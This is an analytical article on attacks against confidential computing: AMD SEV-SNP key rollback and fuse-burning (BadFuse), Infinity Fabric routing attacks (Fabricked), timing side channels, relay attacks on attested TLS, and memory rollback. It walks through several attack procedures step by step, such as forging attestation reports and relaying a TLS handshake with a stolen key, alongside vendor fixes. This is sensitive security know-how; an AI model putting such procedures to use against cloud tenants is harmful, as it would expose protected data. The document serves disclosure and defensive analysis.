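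The procedure also requires that a machine on version 7 cannot pass as one on version 8. Putting the version number in a signed report is not enough, because an attacker who controls the old firmware might steal the attestation key and sign any version number. AMD's earlier SEV had this weakness. Shen and Qin explain that each chip signed with one fixed key, and an attacker could roll back to vulnerable firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any version. Once the key was extracted, AMD could not restore trust in that chip with firmware updates.

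For SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the version. Each processor has a secret root seed in its fuses, tiny links that the factory burns permanently to store bits. At startup, code in read-only memory derives a seed for the installed version n by hashing the root repeatedly:

seed(n) = H applied 255 − n times to the root seed.

Version 8 receives the root hashed 247 times, and version 7 receives it hashed 248 times, so seed(7) = H(seed(8)). The processor then erases the seeds for higher versions and blocks access to the root. Firmware at version 8 can compute the seed for version 7, but an attacker who has stolen seed(7) would have to reverse the hash function to obtain seed(8), which nobody knows how to do. The attacker can therefore produce signatures only for version 7 and below, and an updated verifier rejects them. In the actual scheme, AMD repeats the calculation for three layers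 (the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode), each with its own version number between 0 and 255.

### A permanent bug and a stolen root seed

Shen and Qin describe how this mechanism handled a bug that AMD could not remove from Milan, its first generation of EPYC server processors with SEV-SNP. They then describe an attack on Milan that defeats the mechanism itself.

Milan's read-only boot code accepted encrypted firmware and checked AMD's signature against the encrypted form. Anyone who could change the decryption key could therefore change what the processor executed without invalidating the signature. AMD had listed the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical detail. Shen and Qin worked out how to exploit it. They tried keys until the first four bytes of a genuine AMD file decrypted to a jump instruction, which takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes. The jump led to their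 own code, which they had left in the security processor's memory.

The bug is permanent because nobody can rewrite read-only memory in chips already sold, and Milan does not stop an operator from reinstalling the old bootloader. AMD responded in 2021 by ceasing to distribute encrypted firmware and raising the bootloader's version number. An attacker can still take over the security processor of any Milan machine, but only while the machine starts with the lowest version, and the processor then derives only the keys for that version. Shen and Qin consider this response effective. A relying party that insists on a newer version is safe from the bug even though every chip still has it.

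Their second attack, BadFuse, removes that protection. After startup, Milan blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. The attacker burns one bit of the seed, restarts the machine and checks whether the key derived from the seed has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. After 256 rounds, the attacker knows the original seed and can compute its keys on any computer. A quicker method uses an undocumented feature that lets the attacker burn in their own signing key. They then sign firmware with version number 255, for which the formula above yields the root seed itself, unhashed.

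With the root seed, the attacker can sign reports as version 8, or as a version that AMD has not yet released, so raising the minimum version no longer helps. The root seed from one chip is enough to forge reports that will pass any verifier accepting every genuine Milan processor.

AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the 2021 remedy did not stop anyone from running code on the old firmware. It only protected relying parties with an up-to-date policy, and BadFuse removes that protection. The repairs that Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the fuses and the removal of custom signing keys from the boot code, mostly require new silicon. In the meantime, a cautious verifier could refuse Milan altogether. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, and their method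 of entry does not work on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, where the boot code also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware.

### Fabricked

Fabricked is a better test of the distinctions, because it looks like an architectural flaw but AMD has released a firmware fix. It affects the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that connects the cores, the memory controllers and the attached devices. Server models differ in their memory and devices, so the network's routing rules have to be set each time the server starts. The security processor sets the rules for main memory and protects them against changes. The motherboard's boot firmware (UEFI) then sets the rules for device addresses. The server company can replace this firmware, and AMD's threat model treats it as untrusted.

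The boot firmware is supposed to finish by sending the security processor a request to lock the routing registers. Schlüter and colleagues replaced this request, and a second call that reports the end of startup, with instructions that do nothing. The machine started normally and SEV-SNP was available, but the routing registers stayed unlocked.

They then found a second fault. When the security processor accesses main memory, the fabric checks the rules for devices before the rules for memory. For requests from the ordinary processor cores, it applies the memory rules even if a device rule also matches. A device rule that covers an area of main memory can therefore divert the security processor's writes to a destination that discards them.

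The attackers chose the area that holds the reverse map table, where SEV-SNP records who owns each page in order to restrict the hypervisor. The table is in ordinary main memory, and its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. While the security processor was writing those entries, the false rule kept them from reaching memory. The security processor still reported success, and after the attackers restored the rule, the hypervisor could edit the table.

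From there, Schlüter and colleagues carried out two attacks. In the first, they switched a customer's virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation. Debug mode lets the host use the security processor to decrypt the guest's memory. The setting is one bit in an encrypted record, so they could not write the value they wanted directly, but overwriting the encrypted block produces the right value about half the time. Across 1,006 experiments, they needed 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average, and 21 attempts in the worst case. None of the attempts, including the successful one, is visible to the guest.

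The second attack forges attestation. The host launches the hospital's expected image, copies its 48-byte measurement from the encrypted record, and launches a malicious image instead. Shortly before the guest requests a report, the host pastes in the copied value, and the security processor signs it. The attack worked every time. The hospital receives a genuine signature, its own nonce and the measurement it expected, from a machine running the malicious image. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware but no physical access.

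Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD on 3 August 2025, AMD acknowledged it on 14 August, and it became public in April 2026. The researchers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for older generations and did not want to risk disabling a cloud provider's machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD's advisory on the flaw (AMD-SB-3034, CVE-2025-54510) lists firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

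The eight months of secrecy are awkward because, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, the operators in confidential computing are the potential attackers. Vendors normally tell operators about a flaw first, so that they can install the fix before criminals learn of it. Here, that means customers learn of the flaw after the operators who might attack them.

Fabricked does not involve an excluded attacker, because AMD promises protection against hostile boot firmware. SEV-SNP was also designed to prevent the hypervisor from writing to the table, so the flaw is a mistake, which Schlüter and colleagues trace to two causes. First, the security firmware never checked that the routing registers were locked. A firmware update can correct this, but it must also make the security processor rebuild its map of memory after the registers are locked, because hostile boot firmware could create the overlapping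 rule beforehand. Second, the fabric applies device rules to the security processor's memory requests. The researchers could not establish whether this is a hardware fault, intended behaviour, or the result of a lost signal, so they do not know whether correcting it requires a new chip. If the lock works, an attacker can no longer exploit this second cause in the same way.

Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the update. That is sensible if the provider is honest but careless, but a customer who suspects the provider needs to confirm the update from the attestation evidence, which TCB recovery should make possible. Fabricked changes the measurement in a report, but the published attack does not obtain the attestation key, so a machine with the old firmware still signs with the old version's key. A verifier that requires the new version will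 therefore reject the forged report, while a customer who checks only the measurement and the signature will accept it.

### Other attacks on the same interconnect

The firmware update addresses Fabricked, but researchers keep finding other ways to interfere with the same machinery. *RMPocalypse* (2025) broke SEV-SNP on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 with a single write to the reverse map table during setup. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) moved the addresses of devices inside the processor, such as the power management unit, and so changed where the security processor's writes ended up. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reconfigured a bridge between the security processor and the rest of the chip so that the two no longer agreed on the current contents of memory. This let an attacker read and write the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

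The most similar attack is *Mior* (2026), which its summary describes as "yet again corrupting the routing on the Infinity Fabric". The ETH Zurich team redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. It chose a card because it believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return what it received. Startup finished without errors even though parts of the real table remained unset. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports success in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, the same model as in the Fabricked tests. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding enabled, a newer AMD option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory.

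The team regards Mior as a separate flaw, unrelated to the fix for Fabricked. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. A relying party must therefore repeat TCB recovery, with a higher minimum version, a few months after doing it for Fabricked.

AMD has treated each of these attacks as the result of a mistake, and firmware may well be the right fix for each. But they all stem from AMD's design decision to let untrusted software configure the paths that its trusted processor depends on, and to rely on that processor to detect anything dangerous. Any setting the processor fails to check could allow a new attack. "Architectural" is a fair description of that decision, and no patch has changed it.

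Intel also leaves the boot firmware outside its trusted base. It uses signed modules and microcode to check the configuration, but Schlüter and colleagues could not examine these checks because Intel does not document them. They mention an earlier Google review that looked for this weakness in TDX and found none, which is some evidence in Intel's favour. But the ETH Zurich researchers chose AMD partly because it publishes source code and documentation, so the larger number of published attacks on AMD does not show that its design is worse.

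### Secrets that leak through timing and shared hardware

Side channels leak secrets even when access control works. A protected virtual machine uses the same caches, predictors and execution units as the hypervisor, and its activity affects how quickly they respond. Wilke (2025), in a dissertation on Intel's and AMD's enclaves, summarizes the vendors' approach as access restrictions against hostile software and memory encryption against physical attacks. Neither stops a hypervisor from measuring these changes in response time.

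The hypervisor has an advantage over an ordinary attacker because it decides when the virtual machine runs. It can use a timer to interrupt the machine after every instruction and inspect the shared hardware each time. If a program performs an extra multiplication whenever a bit of its secret key is 1, a hypervisor that counts the instructions can work out the key bit by bit.

Intel anticipated such single-stepping and built a countermeasure into the TDX Module. The module measures how long a virtual machine has run between interruptions. If the time is suspiciously short, the module lets the machine execute a random number of further instructions before the hypervisor regains control. TDXdown, a 2024 attack by Wilke and colleagues, avoided detection by slowing the processor's clock until a single instruction took as long as many normally would. The researchers also showed that the countermeasure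 leaked information, because the hypervisor could determine how many instructions had run in the random interval. Intel corrected the detection in version 1.5.06 of the module. It did not treat the instruction counting as a vulnerability and referred programmers to its advice on writing code whose behaviour does not depend on secrets.

One attack therefore led to two remedies. The faulty detection was a mistake, and a relying party can refuse modules older than the fix. The counting is possible because TDX does not offer protection against it, and Intel leaves that protection to the customer's software.

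The AMD attack *SKYFALL*, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in 2026, exploits gaps in AMD's mitigations for Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. In these flaws, timing reveals data that the processor has handled. The processor's fastest cache can keep a value in any of several slots, called ways. To save time, the processor predicts the way from a short hash of the address, and two addresses can have the same hash. The earlier attacks used hashes of the virtual addresses that programs work with. The researchers found that the processor also hashes physical addresses and those of its own internal memory, so an attacker can choose an ordinary address whose hash matches that of a protected value's address.

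The team got protected data into the cache by having its hypervisor deliberately make a virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, and it does not clean it up as usual, according to The Hacker News. The team recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, they modified the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which made the demonstration easier than a real attack. They argue that a real attacker could instead use a known tool, SEV-Step, to single-step the machine to that point. AMD assigned a new identifier, CVE-2026-40671, listed new microcode dated August 2026, and planned platform firmware for server makers in November.

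Shared hardware can also let an attacker change a protected program's behaviour. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed one such attack, StackWarp, in January 2026. An attacker who controls the hypervisor runs a program on the same core as the victim, using hyperthreading (SMT), which lets one core execute two programs at once. The attacker then changes an undocumented control bit to shift the victim's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program stores its temporary data and return addresses. The researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature, bypassed password checks and ran code in the guest's kernel. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025.

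Ruiyi Zhang, one of the researchers, recommends installing the updates and also temporarily disabling hyperthreading for virtual machines that need especially strong integrity. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that leaving hyperthreading on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees "today". Disabling it reduces the work a server can do, so the operator has a financial reason to leave it on. Customers don't have to trust the operator to disable it, because an SEV-SNP guest's launch policy can forbid running on a machine with hyperthreading enabled.

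These fixes are useful because each one blocks a published attack that a dishonest administrator could copy. Some also close a particular channel for good. AMD's newer processors can hide performance counters, the built-in statistics from which attackers had extracted cryptographic keys. Shen and Qin describe this as a mitigation for that type of attack. If there were only a limited number of such channels, enough fixes would eventually amount to a repair.

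The record so far gives little reason to expect that. Skyfall appeared about a year after the disclosure it builds on and exploited gaps left by the resulting mitigations. Disabling hyperthreading stops an attacker from running on the victim's core at the same time, but PortPrint, an attack that recognizes programs from their use of a core's execution units, works without hyperthreading on SGX, TDX and SEV. TDXRay exploited cache activity that is normal for a tokenizer, so there was no faulty instruction for Intel to correct. These channels all arise because the protected machine shares hardware with the hypervisor, and the fixes leave that sharing in place.

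Fixing the whole class would require ending the sharing or preventing it from revealing information. Renting an entire server removes other customers from the machine, but not the hypervisor. Giving protected workloads separate caches and execution units would require new chips and leave expensive hardware idle. Programmers already write cryptographic routines that take the same steps and access the same memory whatever the data. They could do the same for a tokenizer, though it would run somewhat slower, but nobody has done it for a complete operating system.

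A relying party's options for dealing with a side channel therefore depend on whether the vendor accepts the leak as a mistake. If it does, as with Skyfall and the faulty detection in TDX, the developer can demand the corrected version and check for it in the quote. If the vendor leaves the leak to software, there is no corrected version to demand, and the developer has to find and rewrite the leaking code.

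## Attestation that is not bound to the encrypted connection

Even if the server company has installed every firmware update and the hospital's software checks every field of the quote before it sends patient records, the records can still end up on the wrong machine. A quote describes the machine that produced it, but the records go to whichever machine is at the other end of the encrypted connection. If nothing ties the quote to the connection, an attacker can get a genuine quote from an uncompromised machine, show it to the hospital, and receive the records on another machine.

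This is a relay attack. Attested TLS, the family of protocols that combine attestation with TLS, is meant to prevent it by putting a value that depends on the connection into the evidence, so the client can compare that value with its own connection. On TDX and SEV-SNP machines, the virtual machine writes the value into REPORTDATA, and the hardware signs it without interpreting it. The protection therefore depends on which value the protocol's designers chose.

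### The TLS 1.3 handshake

Every TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys. When only the server proves its identity, the handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version, goes as follows.

1. The client sends a message called ClientHello. It contains a nonce and the value gˣ, where g is a public constant and x is a secret number that the client has just chosen.
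2. The server replies with a ServerHello containing gʸ, where y is its own secret number. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ. An eavesdropper who has seen only gˣ and gʸ can't.
3. Both sides combine the shared secret with a hash of the two Hello messages. The result is a set of handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
4. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a Finished message, which is a checksum of the exchange. It makes the signature with the private key that belongs to the certificate.
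5. The client checks all this and sends its own Finished message. Both sides derive the application keys from the shared secret and a hash of everything up to the server's Finished message. The patient records travel under these keys.

Until step 4, the client cannot tell who is answering. Anyone in the network path can reply with their own gʸ and will then share a secret with the client.

A server can attest before, during or after this exchange. If it attests before, it gives every client the same evidence, usually inside its certificate. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* that an attacker can then replay old evidence. If the server attests during the handshake, the client sends a nonce with its first message and the server returns fresh evidence with its certificate. Standards documents call this intra-handshake or early attestation.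 If the server attests afterwards, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake and then exchange the nonce and the evidence over the encrypted connection, before the client sends anything sensitive.

Several products attested during the handshake, including Cocos AI, an open-source system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines; Contrast, Edgeless Systems' product for confidential containers; and Private Processing, Meta's system for AI features in WhatsApp.

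### Seven bindings and three goals

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to test attestation during the handshake. The user describes the protocol's messages, what the attacker can do, and a property that should hold. ProVerif treats encryption, hashing and signatures as operations that nobody can break, and analyses every order in which the honest parties and the attacker could send messages. It may prove the property or find a sequence of messages that violates it. A violation is a fault in the protocol's logic, so a stronger cipher would not fix it.

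The three researchers built on an existing ProVerif model of TLS 1.3. They gave the attacker control of the network and, where it matters, the private key for the server's certificate. Each property they tested has the same form. If a client accepts evidence on a connection with key k, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with key k′, then k and k′ must be equal. If they differ, the evidence came from a different connection.

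They tested this for three choices of key: the shared secret gˣʸ, the client's handshake key, and the client's application key. Each depends on more of the exchange than the one before it, so a protocol that achieves the goal for the application key also achieves it for the other two. The hospital cares about the application key, since the handshake key encrypts only the client's Finished message, which contains no secrets.

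The table gives the results for seven values that a server could put into its evidence, and the proposed repair. Both come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document that anybody may submit to the IETF.

| Value in the evidence | Same shared secret | Same handshake key | Same application key | Where it was used |
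|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meta's Private Processing, original specification |
| Separate attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails | No known product |
| Early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails | No known product |
| Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails | No known product |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails | No known product |
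| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails | An early IETF draft on attestation in TLS |
| Researchers' proposal | Holds | Holds | Fails | None yet |

A nonce alone does not bind the evidence to a connection, because anyone who receives the nonce can pass it on. The early exporter is slightly better. Both sides can compute it from the ClientHello, which contains gˣ, so it ties the evidence to the client's contribution to the shared secret. But it does not cover the ServerHello, which also determines the handshake key, or the later messages up to the server's Finished message, which also determine the application key.

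The researchers propose changing both the value in the evidence and the message in which the server signs the handshake. These changes bind the evidence to the handshake key. The researchers doubt that any protocol that attests inside the handshake can also bind the evidence to the application key, at least without additional assumptions. The application key depends on a hash of the server's messages, including the one that contains the evidence. To put the application key into the evidence, the server would therefore need the hash of a message that it has not finished writing.

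### A relay attack step by step

The most common binding combines a nonce with the server's public key. In this example, the developer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine V. A dishonest administrator at the server company controls the network and an ordinary computer M, and has obtained the private key for V's certificate.

1. The hospital's software sends a ClientHello with gˣ and an attestation nonce. The administrator routes it to M.
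2. M opens its own connection to V and passes on the hospital's nonce.
3. V hashes the nonce and its public key into REPORTDATA, obtains a quote, and sends the quote and its certificate to M. On this connection M is the client, so it can decrypt them.
4. M answers the hospital with a value gᵐ that it generated itself, along with V's certificate and V's quote. It signs the handshake with V's stolen private key.
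5. The hospital's software finds that the processor is genuine and the measurements are right. The nonce is the one it sent, the public key in the quote matches the certificate, and the signature matches the public key.
6. The hospital encrypts the patient records under a key derived from gˣᵐ. M can compute that key and reads the records.

M can then forward the records to V and return the model's summaries. The hospital gets the service it expected, so nothing about the result would make it suspicious, and M looks like an ordinary client to V. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

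When the evidence contains only a nonce, the administrator doesn't even need V's private key. The quote doesn't refer to the certificate, so M can present its own certificate in step 4. If the client also requires a certificate from a public authority for the service's name, the attacker needs one of those too, which the operator of a service can usually obtain.

### What the attacker must hold

The public vulnerability registry lists this flaw as CVE-2026-33697, "CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker must first extract the key through physical access to the server, side channels, or transient execution attacks, which exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively and then discards. The researchers emphasize that the attack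 works without physical access to the machine, which is correct because the last two methods need only software.

"Ephemeral" is a little misleading here because it refers to the key that signs handshakes, which may last longer than the secret number y, used for only one handshake. The virtual machine generates this signing key at runtime, and if it keeps the key for many connections, one leak exposes all of them.

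Someone may also learn the key without breaking into the enclave. The slides by Sardar and colleagues mention keys supplied from outside the virtual machine, of which the supplier may have a copy, and program bugs that reveal the key. A later version of their draft adds weak randomness. Software inside the virtual machine generates the key, and the quote doesn't show how well it did so. Two virtual machines cloned from the same state might generate the same key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, so the problem can start below the software, although nobody has shown that this exposed a key in attested TLS. StackWarp, the AMD attack that recovered an RSA key from a single faulty signature, is a closer example of what a hostile hypervisor can do without touching the hardware.

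With the relay, a brief leak of a signing key gives an attacker access to everything that clients send for as long as the key remains in use. An attacker with continuous access to all of the enclave's memory doesn't need the relay, because they can read the patient records directly. But many side channels reveal only a few hundred bytes, slowly, and work best on cryptographic code that repeats the same operation. An attacker using one of these could realistically steal a signing key, but not a hospital's whole archive. The relay also works for somebody who got the key legitimately, for instance as the person who installed it.

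The same distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. The TEE Anchor paper, which proposes a scheme for identifying the machine behind a quote, argues that binding the evidence to the server's certificate is enough. This is true if the certificate's private key exists only inside the enclave and never leaks, because M then could not sign the handshake in step 4 above. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet find that the binding fails without that assumption. A relying party that accepts certificate binding should therefore ask where the private key came from, who else could have it, and how often the virtual machine replaces it. CENSUS's test on Google Cloud also relied on certificate binding, with a key pair that the server program generated inside the virtual machine.

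### Attestation after the handshake

After the handshake, the client and server can each use a TLS exporter, a function that derives further secret values from the connection's keys. Both get the same value, and no other connection produces it. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS group in April 2026, Sardar concluded that evidence not tied to the connection through an exporter remains open to relay.

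Cocos AI made this change in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe the new procedure. The client and the server complete a standard handshake. The client then sends a nonce over the encrypted connection, and the server computes

binding = H(public key ‖ Exporter(label, nonce)),

where the label is a fixed text that keeps this use of the exporter apart from others. The server puts the binding into REPORTDATA, and the client computes the same value from its own side of the connection and compares the two.

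The administrator's plan fails at the last check in this protocol. M has one connection with the hospital and another with V. The quote from V contains the exporter value of the connection between M and V, and the hospital computes a different value from its connection with M. V's private key doesn't help M, because M would have to make two separate handshakes produce the same secret.

Oina and Miladinovic claim only that this design meets the middle goal, the one for the handshake key, and describe it as the state of the art for attestation within the handshake. Their claim seems too modest, since their diagram shows that the evidence is sent after the handshake finishes. Sardar and colleagues count Cocos AI among the projects that have moved to attestation after the handshake, and they believe this approach can achieve the goal for the application key.

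When a server attests during the handshake, the client's TLS library can refuse the connection if the evidence is bad, before the application sends anything. If attestation instead follows an ordinary handshake, the connection is already open, and an application written without attestation in mind will start sending at once, perhaps before the quote has arrived. Somebody has to change the application or add a component that holds back its data until the quote has been checked.

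TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, holds back outgoing traffic until the attestation evidence has been verified. The evidence shows that the server's gʸ for this connection originated inside the protected virtual machine. In the relay above, the hospital received gᵐ, which M had generated. M could not supply matching evidence even with V's signing key, because it would need y itself, which the server uses for only one handshake. TLSLatch requires no changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates, and does not encrypt the data a second time. It is aimed at the many existing services whose owners would not rewrite them to add attestation. Its developers, most of whom work at the Chinese security company NSFOCUS or at Chinese universities, report a low overhead.

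Neither an exporter nor TLSLatch helps against an attacker who has stolen an attestation key from some processor, because the attacker can sign a quote for their own connection with any binding they like. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) treats this as a diversion attack, separate from a relay attack, in which a genuine quote is presented over the wrong connection. A key from any machine in the world may be enough for a diversion attack.

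### How serious the flaw is

Press reports in the summer of 2026 said that the core trust mechanism of confidential computing was broken and might have no fix. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with a connection, and that the hardware and the attestation procedure still do what their makers claim. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He is right about the scope of this result. However, the ProVerif analysis assumed that the hardware was sound and did not test it, and the attacks on AMD's interconnect show that this assumption is sometimes false.

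His remedy is Anjuna's own practice. The customer attests each enclave first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and lets both ends derive their private connection from that secret. A machine that never passed attestation lacks the secret, so it cannot pose as one that did. This stops the relay above if the secret stays inside the enclaves. But that relay starts with a private key stolen from an enclave, and Van Lare doesn't discuss what happens if his shared secret leaks in the same way. The sender must also know that the channel used to deliver the secret ends in the enclave that produced the quote. This is the original binding problem, but it now arises once per enclave instead of once per connection. His claim that an attacker can no longer divert a client to another machine is too strong, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can pass the initial check and receive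 the secret.

Sardar and colleagues want to abolish attestation during the handshake. Their main argument besides the relay attacks is that it is redundant. A quote from the start of a connection becomes stale, so a client with a long connection has to request another after the handshake. A protocol that needs this later procedure anyway could also use it for the first quote, right after the handshake. They also object that a client can get details of the server's hardware and firmware before identifying itself, and that signing and checking quotes during the handshake slows it down and can make it time out. Redundancy seems to me the strongest of these arguments for someone designing a protocol from scratch, and it does not depend on how likely a key is to leak.

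The competing view comes from the IETF's working group on Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), which is trying to agree on a standard. Yaron Sheffer, Thomas Fossati and five co-authors withdrew their first design for attestation in the TLS handshake in July 2026, after the CVE. Four of the seven, joined by one new co-author, continued with a successor that still attests during the handshake but uses a different binding value and adds a procedure for attesting again later. In effect, they treat the flaw as a poorly chosen value that a better one can correct. Sardar and colleagues reply that the new value still includes no secret shared by the two ends, and that they have proved the successor insecure with ProVerif and by hand.

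The disagreement is largely about whether a protocol should stay secure after the server's private key leaks. Ordinary TLS doesn't, since anyone with that key can impersonate the server to new clients. By that standard, binding the quote to the server's public key is no worse than TLS itself. But the hospital asks for a quote because it does not want to rely on the operator's handling of keys, and the exporter gives it a stronger guarantee with little extra overhead. That is a good reason for new designs to attest after the handshake. In an existing design whose keys never leave the enclave, the risk is real but smaller than the headlines suggested.

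All the parties have something at stake. Anjuna sells the alternative that Van Lare recommends. Sheffer and his co-authors have spent years on their design, and several of them have written papers with Sardar. Sardar and colleagues receive credit for each vulnerability they report, and they have campaigned through dozens of talks and a draft that went from version 14 in late August to version 67 on 26 November. Their central result still has outside support. It passed peer review at the ESORICS conference, and Cocos AI accepted it against its own interest.

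### Repairs and further CVEs since August 2026

The researchers first told a vendor about the flaw on 7 October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. *TLS and TEEs*, a blog post by the affected project, Cocos AI, acknowledged the weakness and said that Meta, Contrast and the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype shared it. The CVE followed on 26 March. According to NVD, the flaw affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel machines, and a complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not remove it. NVD calls the weakness architectural and listed no patch at publication. Version 0.9.0 later fixed it with new software at both ends, without changing any chip.

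The consortium's attestation group archived its prototype on 22 July. Privasys, which maintained versions of two programming libraries with attestation built into TLS, published advisories on 3 September and switched to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), the November version of the draft, reports that all major implementations have given up early attestation, but its table lists Contrast and Meta's Private Processing as still vulnerable.

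Meta's original specification used the client's TLS nonce for binding. According to Sardar's March slides (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the system without formal methods. By mid-September the researchers listed an updated specification that uses an attestation nonce and the server's public key instead. Both bindings fail all three goals in the ProVerif results, but the new one should make the attack harder in practice because a relay now requires the server's private key. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July confirming that Contrast was open to relay attacks. The researchers name Meta's system and Contrast because they could examine them, and they warn that closed-source products may well be worse.

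In late August, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) announced ten further CVEs in an earlier version of the same draft. By their own count on 26 November, there were 20 published CVEs, including the original one, and 39 published GitHub advisories, with at least 57 more CVEs in process. One published advisory has a score of 9.8 out of 10, the highest they had predicted, but does not yet have a CVE number.

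These totals overstate the number of ways to attack a handshake. At least six of the CVEs concern Privasys, and five of those appear to describe the same missing binding in five of its software packages. The highest-scoring CVE concerns Contrast's container policies, which failed to detect some substituted images. That fault is serious, but attesting later in the connection would not fix it. Sardar and colleagues say their list covers the whole surrounding system, including key storage and message parsing, and argue that early attestation makes such systems needlessly complex. The list is weak evidence for that argument because it does not compare these systems with similar ones that attest later.

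Among the new entries, two advisories from August bear directly on binding. They concern the client software that Cocos AI used to check evidence. On AMD machines, the client could accept a report whose REPORTDATA field was empty or missing. A client with this bug does not check the binding, so an attacker could relay a report without stealing any key, however well the designers had chosen the value for that field. On Intel machines, the client could accept evidence from a different session.

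The SEAT group has not settled this. The successor draft by Sheffer and his co-authors had reached version 9 by late November, and Sardar and colleagues still consider it vulnerable. A third proposal they had criticized, which also attested during the handshake, is now archived. Their own document is an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF and no recorded consensus. A developer who needs attested TLS before the group agrees can already use TLS's standard exporter, but must ensure that the client and server compute the binding the same way.

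## Why encrypted server memory can still be read or rolled back

Binding a quote to the connection helps only if nobody has stolen the attestation key and the quote contains the measurement the hardware took at launch. On an Intel server, both the key and the measurement are sometimes stored in encrypted memory outside the processor package. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers stole attestation keys and forged measurements by observing or tampering with such memory, without breaking the cipher.

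### Three guarantees for one address

Memory protection can offer three guarantees. Confidentiality means that nobody without the key can learn what the data are. Integrity means that the processor detects if somebody else has altered them. Freshness means that the processor always reads the latest version it wrote.

Suppose the hospital's application uses address 5000 to record whether a certain doctor may open patient files. On Monday the value is "allowed", and the processor writes its ciphertext, 7A. On Tuesday the doctor leaves the hospital, the application changes the value to "blocked", and the processor writes 2F. An attacker who copied 7A on Monday puts it back on Tuesday night. The processor decrypts it with the correct key and gets "allowed", so the doctor has access again. The attacker can do this without knowing the key or what 7A stands for.

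Integrity protection gives each value a tag, which is a short checksum that the processor computes from the ciphertext and its address using a secret key. An attacker who writes 7B at address 5000 can't compute the matching tag, so the processor rejects the value. But an attacker who saved Monday's ciphertext and tag can write both back on Tuesday, and the processor will accept them because they still match.

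To detect the rollback, the processor needs a record of the latest write, such as a count of writes to address 5000. If the tag also depends on the count, Monday's tag, computed for write 1, fails the check once the count is 2. The count must be stored inside the processor, or protected by a chain of checks that ends there, so that the attacker can't roll it back too.

### What repeated ciphertext gives away

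Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically. Intel's processors use AES-XTS, a standard method that encrypts 16 bytes at a time and includes the address in the calculation. The same 16 bytes have different ciphertexts at different addresses, but at any one address they always have the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel (2026) calls this a codebook in a technical paper on memory protection.

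Somebody who can watch address 5000 therefore learns when the value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. If 7A reappears on Wednesday, the doctor has access again. An observer who learns what one ciphertext stands for, perhaps because the program always stores the same value at startup, can recognize that value whenever it returns. Intel's paper describes how an attacker can build a separate dictionary this way for each of the four 16-byte blocks in a 64-byte line.

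The dictionary is more useful when a block can take fewer values. A block that is constant except for one yes-or-no flag has only two ciphertexts, and an observer soon knows both. A block of model weights can take too many values for the observer to fill in the dictionary in practice, so nobody can read a 140-gigabyte model off the memory bus this way. The attack is dangerous for programs that repeatedly write small secret values to the same place, as cryptographic code often does.

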